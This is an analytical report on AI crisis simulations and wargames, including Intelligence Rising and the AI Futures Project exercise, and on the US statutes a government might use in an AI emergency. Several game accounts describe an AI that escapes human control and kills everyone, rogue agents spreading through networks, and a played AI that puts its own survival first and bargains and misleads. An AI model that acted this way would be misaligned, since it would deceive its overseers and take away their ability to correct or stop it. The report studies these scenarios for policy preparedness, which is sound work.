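The call for independent testing deserves slightly less weight because AISI, which tests AI models, helped to develop the exercise. Mila, another organiser, has a similar connection to the scenario's main source, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Mila's Yoshua Bengio chairs with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Still, American players without these organisers asked for much the same thing. The situation also called for testing, because the cabinets needed to know what one particular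 model could do before the meeting ended, and an international report covers AI systems in general.

The national agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not triage. For example, if forty organisations report intrusions on the same morning and an agency has ten response teams, it is likely to help whoever calls first. A baseline might let the agency identify one of the forty as a water company with outdated control software and a million customers.

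Proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Only the simulated attacks would remain useful after the open rival appeared. In a simulation, a friendly team, perhaps using FlowGPT itself, looks for weaknesses so that the operator can repair them before criminals find them. The government then has to guard the list of weaknesses carefully. Some repairs take months because a water plant cannot simply shut down, so the work has to begin well before a crisis.

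The European Commission is more confident in the existing rules. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes current cybersecurity law as a solid framework, robust to new threats if governments implement it effectively. The officials doubted, at least indirectly, that governments would do so. A law can require every power company to manage its risks without giving the cabinet a list of the weakest companies.

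The missing baseline also limits what a government can tell people. Players found specific, practical information for those most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence. For example, telling hospital technicians to disconnect a certain product tonight is more useful than a minister's appeal for vigilance, but someone has to know which hospitals use the product.

### Asking other countries for help

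The open rival crossed borders, so no cabinet could deal with it alone. Players had to decide whether to share threat intelligence only within a small group of trusted countries or more widely, even with possible adversaries. Sharing within a small group is less likely to reveal what agencies know and how they learned it. But the criminals may be working from a country outside the group, or through hacked computers there, and that country can't act if it isn't warned. Officials could separate in advance the instructions for repairing a flaw, which can usually go to everyone once a repair exists, from the identities of sources, which stay within the group.

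International negotiations were too slow for the crisis, and the officials wanted multilateral arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Even NATO allies had difficulty synchronising their responses across several time zones in an exercise on AI-enabled hybrid warfare (hostile action that combines methods such as hacking, sabotage and propaganda), according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). FDD recommends practising more often under these conditions.

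The European players also saw the crisis as an opportunity, because it brought attention, money and political will that a government could use for lasting preparations. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only once a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great to ignore. If both views are right, governments are most willing to agree during a crisis, when they have the least time to negotiate. It would then help for diplomats to draft an agreement beforehand, even if no minister will sign it yet, so that only a few points remain to be settled during the crisis.

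### The Canadian workshop

The officials at the Ottawa workshop in March 2025 had more time to think. Everyone received a background paper beforehand, and the groups then discussed what various futures in 2030 would mean for national security. CIGI does not say how many of the roughly 30 participants were officials. The workshop gives some evidence of what people close to the subject think Canada lacks, but little of how fast the country would decide, because nobody had to advise a prime minister within the hour.

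Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote CIGI's report, built the scenarios from five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 possible combinations, favouring extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. The selection therefore doesn't show which outcomes are likely. Three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030. They think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence developed so soon, but they included two scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that result.

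The table separates what participants said from what the two authors proposed.

| Scenario for 2030 | What participants worried about | What participants proposed | What Cass-Beggs and da Mota proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: AI is little better than in 2026, but cheap and in use everywhere | Security services that adapt too slowly; many systems that depend on the same AI | More information-sharing between security services and companies; ways to keep skilled staff | Promote adoption of reliable AI; strengthen cyberdefence |
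| Precarious Precipice: AI beats people at many tasks and could jump to AGI at any time | Loss of the human skill to do vital work; middle powers caught between blocs | Licences for AI development; incident reports modelled on aviation | Monitor AI research; if necessary, agree internationally to limit adoption |
| Hypercompetition: two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence | Rivals that misjudge each other's strength and strike first | Careful export controls; channels for sharing information between rivals | International cooperation to reduce the risk of war |
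| Hyperpower: one company or state controls the only superintelligence | A nuclear strike to stop the leader; permanent rule by whoever is in control | Emergency plans; archives that do not depend on computers | Checks and balances, possibly international, against takeover by one faction |
| Rogue superintelligence: nobody controls it | Events too fast for decision-makers; countermeasures that cause mass starvation | Response plans, research on control and, above all, agreements to avoid the situation | The ability to prevent superintelligence anywhere until there is evidence that people can control it |

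In the closing session, participants repeatedly raised early warning, which they considered inadequate. They wanted open international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete measures and a planned response for each trigger. The European cabinets also asked for triggers, but theirs would be set off by attacks already under way, while the Canadian ones would be set off by a new capability before anyone had used it. A government probably needs both, because monitors may miss a capability and waiting for damage delays the response.

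Participants also thought that policy moved too slowly for the technology, and that technical and policy people worked too far apart. Several said the workshop was the first time people from such different backgrounds had met to discuss these topics. One questioned whether current privacy law had put Canada in the right position. Because the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, readers cannot tell whether such a remark came from an intelligence officer or a software executive. CIGI summarises seven separate discussions of the scenarios, so some views in the table may come from only a handful of people.

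Two of those discussions are especially relevant to a country with a powerful ally. When participants imagined China with the only superintelligence, they saw no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They were less worried about the United States, which they regarded as an ally with similar values. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed, some participants suggested hoping to be on America's good side, which officials cannot use as a plan. The group that examined American control in detail was not reassured either, and several members saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk. Canada could suffer badly in such a war even if its ally had won the technological race.

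Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main recommendation is to prepare now for every scenario, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even if the chance were only 5%, the consequences would be so large that having no plan would be irresponsible. This is a good reason to write a plan, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on preparation, since a finance ministry must also consider other unlikely disasters.

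The two authors divide possible measures into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in most of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which guard against the worst outcome of a particular one. Because AI might advance suddenly, they suggest that governments may need to begin both as soon as possible, though a cautious government would carry out the no-regrets actions and only keep the bets ready. Some of the bets conflict, so a government could draft them all but could not fully carry them all out at once. For AI Stall, the authors would remove regulatory barriers to speed up adoption, and for Precarious Precipice they would establish international limits on adoption.

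The executive summary of their report lists, among recommendations that participants raised, preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. The account of the discussions contains a narrower version, in which the group on rogue superintelligence considered it most important to avoid that scenario through international agreements. The report therefore does not establish that Canadian security officials support a worldwide halt to AGI. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily reflect all their views.

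Canada published an AI strategy in June 2026, 15 months after the workshop. It did not address security or military considerations, according to Policy Forum Politique, a Canadian series of expert opinions. One contributor, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, cites the workshop and argues that the government should have set a mandate and a budget for dealing with the most serious AI risks. An organiser could base another exercise on either of two existing sets of scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight unit whose staff facilitated two of the workshop groups, sets out four scenarios for questioning policy assumptions in *Foresight on AI* (2026). Britain's Government Office for Science has published five, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026).

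### Governing without a leading developer

The FlowGPT scenario gave each European cabinet a frontier developer of its own, which few European governments have. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that European models are six to twelve months behind the leading ones and that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The first turn therefore puts the players in a position similar to the US government's. The second turn, in which a powerful model comes from elsewhere and the government cannot withdraw it, is closer to the usual position of a middle power, a country with some influence but no leading AI developer.

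Neither turn covers a model controlled by a foreign company. A European minister can ask an American firm for help, but the firm also answers to Washington. This became a problem with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* describes how two reasons for refusal can reinforce each other, since companies can cite the risk of EU regulation and Washington can cite national security. Britain's position differed because it had designed its institute to test models, not only to coordinate regulators. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos, so the exclusion was either incomplete or temporary. But a government that needs an answer within hours doesn't have time to negotiate access first.

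The lag also affects defence. If criminals can use the newest American or Chinese model and a hospital's defenders have one a year older, the defenders may miss flaws the attackers find. Grimm argues that relying on weaker European models for the sake of sovereignty is becoming untenable, and that the new institutes should secure access to frontier AI for their governments. Da Mota, writing in Policy Forum Politique, worries more about dependence. He argues that the information environment relies on models from a few foreign private firms, and that more Canadian computing power would not change this. He wants the government to set terms for how AI enters public institutions and to preserve people's ability to check its output. Both concerns are reasonable. A government could contract for access to the best foreign model and still keep a weaker one that its own trained staff can run, in case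 a foreign company or government cuts off the better one.

Middle powers also have less choice about how the United States and China compete. Players in Two Moonshots argued about whether the United States should race China or seek an understanding with it, and the President could have attempted either. Canada and the Netherlands can decide whom to support and what to ask in return. After an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency, a smaller country might also have to wait for an ally to share evidence of who was responsible.

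Devlen thinks this weakness is a reason to plan. He argues that because Canada will not build AGI, it should try to shape the rules while it still can. Negele and colleagues similarly propose an authoritative AGI Preparedness Report for Europe, led by someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility. They say European governments' attention to the issue is uneven at present. A prominent report might well get those governments' attention. But the European cabinets mostly lacked more specific things, such as a threshold, a list of weak systems and a contract with reporting duties. Governments could start on those without agreeing about AGI or getting permission from Washington or Beijing.

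A second European series could test the part of the problem that FlowGPT leaves out by having the model belong to an American company. One person would play the company's chief executive and another would play the White House. In the first turn, the cabinet would ask for records of the criminals' accounts, and the chief executive would reply that the White House had to approve the request first.

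## Games in which rival governments and companies compete

In most of the exercises described so far, everyone plays for the same government, and the organisers script anything China or an AI company does. Other designers give those roles to players. The person playing a chief executive can then refuse a request, lie about a model or ask for money, and the team playing China can respond to an export ban. How capable AI becomes can depend on what the teams invest in. These games are wargames, although their designers often call them tabletop exercises.

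Rival governments and companies compete in two games, Intelligence Rising and an exercise from the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project also produced AI 2027, a forecast in which AI that improves itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The published accounts do not include the number of officials who have played either game. Most known sessions of Intelligence Rising were for universities, training courses, think tanks and companies.

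### How Intelligence Rising works

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early structured version with eight players in four teams. The US and Chinese teams each have a president and a defence chief. The Alphabet and Tencent teams each have a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), or about three in a shortened version. US elections come every second turn, so a turn covers two years.

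Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, set out the later rules. With the negotiations from the early version, a turn runs roughly as follows:

1. The facilitator tells everyone what has changed in the world.
2. The teams negotiate with one another.
3. Each team picks at most two policy actions and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep either kind of decision secret.
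4. When all the teams have committed themselves, the facilitator resolves their choices together.
5. The facilitator announces the public results and tells each team privately how its secret efforts went.

A policy action can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a blockade or a recruitment drive. Its success depends on the team's budget, soft power (roughly, influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power. Because of the two-action limit, a government may have to choose between regulating a product and protecting the product's developer from spies.

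Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which earlier discoveries each new one requires. In the early version, a team rolls one die for each unit of AI "talent" it assigns to a project. Teams can put talent into basic research, which opens up later technologies, or into products, which bring benefits sooner. Safety research competes for the same capacity. Some products cause "concerns", such as disinformation, that reduce global stability unless somebody deals with them.

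At the fourth and last level of the tree, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator asks the team whether it wants to delay deployment, and if it goes ahead, dice decide whether the system is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but everybody can lose together. If two teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. Suppose every system has a 70% chance of being safe. The world then has a 70% chance with one developer, 49% with two and 34% with three. (Real systems might share methods and so succeed or fail together, which would make these differences smaller.)

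### One turn as an example

In this invented turn, Alphabet has five units of talent and Tencent has four. A project succeeds if at least one of its dice shows a six. The table leaves out policy actions that don't affect the story.

| Team | In public | In secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bans chip exports to China | — | Tencent will have one die fewer next turn; global stability drops from 7 to 6 |
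| China | Subsidises chip factories | Hacks Alphabet | The hack succeeds |
| Alphabet | Puts two dice into safety research | Puts three dice into a new kind of language model | The safety project fails; the model works |
| Tencent | Puts four dice into a consumer product | — | The product succeeds and raises a concern about privacy |

Alphabet's secret project had a 42% chance of success. It would have had a 60% chance with all five dice, but some went to safety research, which had only a 31% chance of producing anything. This gives a player who fears that Tencent is close behind a reason to skip safety research.

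Everyone now hears about the export ban, the factories, the product and Alphabet's failed safety project. Alphabet also learns that it has the new model, and China learns that it has a copy. The US government knows about neither. In the next turn, Alphabet may decide that it is two years ahead and has time for more safety research, while China prepares to use the same model against Alphabet. The players learn who knew what only in the debrief. A scriptwriter could have written the same surprise into an exercise for a committee, but here it results from choices two teams made for their own reasons.

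### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The 2025 study covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitator was meant to fill in a form after each game with the main events and the importance of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, but forms exist for just 17 games. Facilitators also wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games and asked them to list answers to three questions, including which storylines kept recurring. He then led a session in which the three facilitators grouped their answers.

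The findings therefore rest largely on three people's memories. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened in "most games", they are not reporting a count from 43 records. The three also designed the game and wrote the study, and they regularly compared notes while running it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They acknowledge all of this, and add that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

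Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually with eight to 12 players. Sixteen of these were for university courses, academics or students, seven for think tanks or other non-profit organisations, six for training courses outside universities, four for AI companies and two for insurers. The study labels the other three clients only as "other". No client is identified as a government, although some players may have been officials. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

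The companies usually raced each other. They poached researchers from one another and told both governments how much safety mattered, but put most of their own effort into more capable AI. Near the end they rushed to fill gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. Several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and it could wipe out a lead just before the game ended. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Military conflict never improved the outcome.

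Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and usually at least one party broke them. Talks that began under time pressure in the last turns seldom satisfied both states. Games went better when governments recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check compliance. The facilitators came to think that a treaty should also guarantee each side's independence after the other builds transformative AI. They reason that a government that expects its rival to dominate it forever may attack while it still can, even if the rival's system is perfectly safe. It is hard to see what would make the winner keep such a promise, and the facilitators don't claim to know.

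Companies and governments also had different interests, especially on the American side. The US government spent early turns persuading its companies to join forces, and the companies often wanted favourable regulation in return. American companies deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies did. When a government and its companies formed a partnership, the companies usually kept the final say over deployment, while the government provided protection. Players in the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit at one table and plan together, although nobody had told them to.

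Some of these patterns are close to what the rules would produce anyway:

| Pattern in the games | Design choice that makes it more likely |
|---|---|
| Governments react late | The designers set up the game so that companies outrun governments that do not act early |
| China takes over its companies more easily | A US takeover must pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or the courts |
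| Treaties break down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to cheat |
| AI advances faster than players expected | The designers chose a pace faster than their own median estimates |

The designers had reasons for these choices. They wanted players to see that progress might be quick, and a short timeline also keeps the world's politics recognisable. They later found the pace surprisingly accurate. Congress and the courts might well obstruct a takeover. But the patterns in the table add little for readers who already accept the rules and give others no reason to be persuaded.

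No team that was ready to deploy transformative AI ever held back over an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew about the risks and facilitators explicitly offered the option of delay in almost every game. This is the most informative result, and the rules did not push players towards it. Some teams did pause before anyone was ready to deploy, and this often helped. Real leaders might be more careful. A player who delays gives up an exciting ending, and one who deploys loses nothing real if the dice go badly, whereas a president would be risking the country. But a president would also face pressure from voters, generals and investors that is hard to reproduce in a game.

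The facilitators also report that the Chinese government in these games usually took safety at least as seriously as the American one. Most players came from Europe and the United States, so this is better evidence of how they imagine China than of what the real Chinese government would do. According to the same study, even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

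### From a chip ban to Taiwan

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The article doesn't give the number of former officials or mention any serving ones.

An hour into the game, when the scenario had reached 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, who was facilitating, announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, presumably because the ban left China with less to lose. Taiwan has the most advanced chip factories in the world, and as long as China can buy their chips, a war over the island would cut off its own supply. An invasion would also deprive the US of the chips, so an export ban meant to preserve a lead in AI could give China a reason to go to war.

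One could also argue the opposite, since China depends on trade for much more than AI chips, and an invasion would risk a war with the United States whatever happened to the factories. In Paris the facilitator, not the players, raised the odds, so the episode shows what an expert in AI strategy believes about Taiwan. The larger study comes closer to showing how players themselves behave. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason the Chinese team moved against Taiwan and seized its chip factories. This set back American developers but did not stop them.

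Later in the Paris game, research breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and no team had spent anything on safety that turn. One team then deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and eventually killed everyone. Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with a visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong. TIME points out that the rules incorporate the organisers' view that very powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous. An office that books Intelligence Rising should therefore treat it mainly as teaching or persuasion.

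### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player takes the role of the AI. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a post he announced in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. There were about a dozen players, and the other roles included a US President, a White House chief of staff and one person representing everyone who works on AI safety. Adler says the players drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security, but he doesn't say whether any of them had worked for a government.

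Each round takes 30 minutes and covers a few months. Another participant says a whole session lasts six hours or more. AI capabilities advance at the pace of the AI 2027 forecast unless the players interfere, for example by agreeing to a pause. In Intelligence Rising, players have to earn each advance with research and dice. Following the forecast saves a lot of bookkeeping, but the game then assumes the forecast is right, so a team cannot discover during play that progress is slower than the organisers think.

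Dice determine the AI's values before play begins, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers intend. The values can be good, bad or mixed. Adler's AI would put its own survival above what was right for humanity if forced to choose, though it was not malicious. It could also bargain and mislead, unlike the silent agents in Robot Insurgency.

A person is a limited stand-in for a superintelligent opponent. Adler notes that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. A game can also overstate what AI can do, since the facilitator may allow an AI character to do things that no real system could. In one later session, the AI gained power mainly by persuading people, and one player was not sure that real systems would be that convincing.

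### Two sessions with opposite endings

That player had also been in an earlier session and published a comparison of the two without naming the other players. In the first, the US government was more capable and more worried about AI than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, the pause held, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the cautious and capable government, and the other human players behaved as people expected their real counterparts to behave. China could not get an agreement, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support its proposal, and the AIs won easily.

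The player attributes this to American leverage. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad, and without a deal it will probably beat China in the race, at some risk that AI takes over. China therefore accepts almost any American offer that gives it a share of the benefits, but it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't worry about a takeover.

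Suppose that without a deal the United States has a 70% chance of winning the race, China has a 10% chance, and there is a 20% chance that AI takes over and both lose. Suppose also that a deal would remove the takeover risk and divide all the benefits of advanced AI, counted as 100 points, between the two countries. If both governments understand the odds, the United States would accept anything above 70 points and China anything above 10, which leaves 20 points to bargain over. A government that ignores the takeover risk assumes that one of the two countries must win, so it overestimates its own chance and demands more.

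| Chances without a deal | Who ignores the takeover risk | US minimum | Chinese minimum | Points left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 70%, China 10%, AI 20% | Nobody | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| US 70%, China 10%, AI 20% | China | 70 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| US 70%, China 10%, AI 20% | United States | 87.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Both countries 40%, AI 20% | Either one | 40 or 50 | 50 or 40 | 10 |

A deal becomes almost impossible if the leading country ignores the risk, but its chances hardly change if only the weaker country does. This result supports the player's explanation, and it holds even if nobody plays badly. However, the calculation uses invented numbers and assumes that both sides would keep the deal, which players of Intelligence Rising usually did not do.

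The designers decided how large the American lead was, that the takeover risk was serious, and that the American government in the second session would not share China's concern. They also started the story about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build support. One organiser thought afterwards that China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try again. Chance may also have contributed to the results. If half of all dice rolls give the AI dangerous goals, the first AI would be harmless and the second dangerous in a quarter of all pairs of sessions, whatever the governments did.

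Leverage is therefore a good hypothesis after the two sessions, and a few more sessions could test it. The organisers could give the AI the same goals each time and run the cautious Chinese government once with computing power equal to America's and once with a start three years before superintelligence. Leverage is the likely explanation if the Chinese team gets its agreement with equal computing power, but time mattered more if an earlier start is enough.

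### Competing teams or a single committee

Competing teams are useful mainly because somebody has an interest in defeating a bad plan. A committee can recommend a secret pause with China without anyone challenging it, but in a game the person playing Tencent may cheat on the pause. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome much better than people who only imagined the other side's position.

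Games can also show officials consequences that no scriptwriter planned. In the session with the cautious Chinese government, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important. If Taiwan's factories normally add 3% to the world's AI computing power each month, and strikes destroy 80% of what exists, a month's production equals 15% of what remains.

But games represent each government in far less detail than single-government exercises do. Two or three people play the entire United States, so nobody finds out that the Treasury and the armed forces each expect the other to act. In each of the European cabinet exercises, Shamir and colleagues put 15 to 20 senior officials in a single government. Games also take two or three times as long as RAND's two-hour sessions, which makes it harder to recruit senior people. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team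 had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". The results are also hard to compare from game to game, as RAND's designers pointed out in 1993.

A game's outcome also depends heavily on rulings the facilitator must make within seconds. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed somewhat in how they handled the takeover of a company or the safety of an advanced system. A participant in the AI Futures exercise wanted faithful responses to players' creative strategies instead of quick decisions by an overworked facilitator. An organiser can have a separate expert make the rulings and the notetaker record each one with its reason. Readers could then tell whether a war began because a team chose it or because the expert thought it likely.

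The clearest evidence that serving officials have played such games comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, who told TIME that in 2022 he began planning for the possible arrival of AGI, with meetings in the White House Situation Room. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce and other offices tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, and played them against each other under different conditions. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring Intelligence Rising to an audience in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

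An office that cannot get senior officials for five hours could use the two formats in sequence. Researchers and former officials would first play several competitive games, and the organisers would note how the Chinese and company teams most often responded to, say, an export ban. The organisers could use that response to open the second turn of a two-hour committee exercise with serving officials. The officials would face a reaction that other players had chosen, and could spend their time on how their own departments would respond.

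The committee would also have to examine steps that players can take quickly in a game. When a US team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator rolls dice for resistance from Congress or the courts, and the game continues. Outside the game, officials would first have to ask which law allowed them to do it.

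## Which legal powers governments have and lack

When a player says "we cannot do that", the notetaker should find out why, because the remedy depends on the reason. If no office clearly has the legal power to order the action, this is an authority gap, and usually only a legislature can close it. If the action is lawful but the government lacks the means, this is a capability gap, which takes money and time to close. If several offices could act but each waits for another because responsibility is unclear, a president or prime minister can assign responsibility in a memo.

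No US federal statute plainly lets the President order an American company to stop selling an AI model to Americans, which is an authority gap. The Commerce Department can demand a developer's safety test results, but this achieves little if nobody there can interpret them, which would be a capability gap. The capability gap seems real. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable at the US Capitol in September 2025, where panellists said the government lacked the institutional capacity to respond to more autonomous AI. About 80 people took part, including two members of Congress, but the Federation does not say how many others were officials.

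Responsibility is unclear when a crisis involves several departments. Six US departments can use the President's power to put government orders at the front of a supplier's queue, each for its own type of resource. An emergency at a single data centre could involve the Energy Department for the electricity and the Commerce Department for the computers.

Governments have uncertain legal authority for many of the actions that players want to take. In these cases, a statute is worded broadly enough to support the order, but no court has ruled on such a use. An honest lawyer would say that the order might be legal, and a cautious official may then decide not to issue it.

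### What US law allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War and lets the President direct private industry for national defence, a term Congress has repeatedly widened. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three surviving parts. Title I lets the government put its contracts first, Title III pays for new production, and Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

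The President can also block transactions that involve a foreign country or national under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) covers the closure of communications equipment. Export controls require a Commerce Department licence to send certain goods, software or data abroad.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* concludes that such laws could not support a full licensing system for AI, but it finds many partial uses for them. The memo often cites President Biden's AI order, which has since been repealed, so it is more reliable on the statutes than on current policy.

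The times in the table are rough estimates for issuing an order that lawyers have already drafted. Compliance would take longer.

| Action | US power that might apply | Trigger | Who decides | How fast | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a developer's technical information | DPA, section 705 | The President considers it necessary to administer the DPA; no emergency required | President; Commerce by delegation | Days | Continuous reporting by AI companies |
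| Stop a model's deployment in the US | DPA, Title I | A national defence need | President or a delegated department | Days | Using a production law to prevent something |
| | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | An "unfair or deceptive" practice | The Commission, then usually a settlement or a court | Months | Treating an unsafe release as unfair |
| Stop a model's sale abroad | IEEPA | A declared emergency that arises largely outside the US | President | Hours to days | Whether model weights are exempt "informational materials" |
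| Isolate a data centre | Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed national emergency for radio devices; war or a threat of war for wire networks | President | Hours to days | Any use against a data centre |
| Shut down connected machines | Section 706 for some radio devices; separate safety laws for aircraft and vehicles | Depends on the machine | President or the sector's regulator | Hours for aircraft; longer for most others | Whether robots and cars fall under section 706 |
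| Fund a project | DPA, Title III | A finding that the product is essential to national defence | President | Days to weeks; longer if Congress must approve | Paying for an AI model instead of chips or factories |
| Take over a project | No clear power; DPA, Title I can compel some contracts | A national defence need | President or a delegated department | Days, then a court challenge | Forcing a company to make something it does not sell |
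| Restrict an open-weight model | Export controls, before publication | Commerce finds a risk of a prohibited use | Commerce | Days | Whether a ban on publishing weights violates free speech |

Obtaining information is legally the easiest of these. Section 705 allows the President to collect it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden relied on the DPA in October 2023, when he ordered developers of powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce was requiring reports by late January 2024. A subpoena to one company during a crisis could be much quicker. However, the department had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, and its last survey on AI was in 1994. Nobody had challenged the continuing reporting requirement in court when the Institute wrote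 its memo. President Trump later rescinded the order.

The Trump administration prefers to request early access to AI models rather than require it. Its June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. Even if every developer cooperated fully, the order would not cover models that companies use only internally, because those models have no release date.

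Stopping a model is much harder. The Institute suggests that the government could use Title I to order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or to steer scarce chips to companies that meet safety conditions. It calls such uses unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks they are unlikely. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, an undisputed emergency, officials used Title I to get more masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone from making something.

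The Federal Trade Commission can act against practices likely to injure consumers, even before any injury occurs. In several cases, its settlements required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. Such a settlement might eventually remove a dangerous model from the market, but it would come too late for a Principals Committee that meets again in a week.

### The culprit affects the law

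IEEPA looks like the most powerful emergency statute on the list and, by the Institute's count, was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976. But it covers only threats that come "in whole or in substantial part" from outside the United States, and it lets the President regulate only transactions with a foreign element.

This makes it legally important to identify the source of the attack, which the players of Robot Insurgency (50 people, 17 of them current or former officials) may not have noticed. The President's lawyers could easily show a foreign threat if China launched the attack, but they would have a harder case in the first turn if AI agents escaped from a company in California. By the second turn the agents have spread through networks worldwide, so the lawyers could argue that a substantial part of the threat is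 now abroad. They might also rely on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, which President Biden's order reused to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Neither argument would clearly allow the President to stop an American company from serving an American customer.

The same problem affects data centres. Section 706(c) lets the President close or take over certain radio stations and devices in a proclaimed national emergency. The devices must emit signals between 10 kHz and 100 GHz and be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The Institute thinks this could arguably cover most computers in a data centre but doubts that courts would agree. Section 706(d) fits better because it covers wire communication, which plausibly includes the cables that connect a data centre to the internet. But the President must first proclaim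 a war or a threat of war. An attack by China could meet that condition, but if no state controls the agents, it is hard to say who the country would be at war with.

A government would not need legal power to compel an owner who agreed to disconnect its servers, and a cloud company that finds rogue agents on its servers has strong reasons to agree. The law matters most when the owner disagrees about the danger, or when disconnecting the site would ruin its other customers. A company might reasonably want a formal order before it cuts off a hospital, because the order could protect it from lawsuits.

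No single law covers the selective shutdown that players wanted. Drones are the easiest case, because the Federal Aviation Administration can issue emergency safety orders that take effect at once. Road vehicles come under a different regulator, whose main tool is the recall of defective products. A delivery robot on the pavement may fall under neither regulator. The emergency power in section 706 of the Communications Act probably doesn't cover it either, because that power applies to devices suitable for use as navigational aids beyond five miles. Players who ask "can we switch off the robots?" are therefore asking several legal questions. A department could answer most of them in advance by listing, for each type of machine, the regulator, the statute and the telephone number of the person who signs the order.

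### Paying for a project or taking it over

The President does have statutory authority to grant requests for state support like the company's in Two Moonshots. Title III of the DPA allows loans, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. The amounts are small by the standards of AI: the DPA Fund can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money from year to year, less than half a percent of the $200 billion Chinese programme in that scenario. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for one shortfall normally need an act of Congress.

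Presidents can bypass some of these limits. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes a plan to spend $150 million on fuel production. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a law firm's summary from October, says that the President waived statutory requirements to speed up support for oil production and refining. He could presumably try the same for an AI developer. Experts told CBS that the money would do little for fuel prices in the short term because refineries need months to bring units back into service. Data centres and power stations face similar delays.

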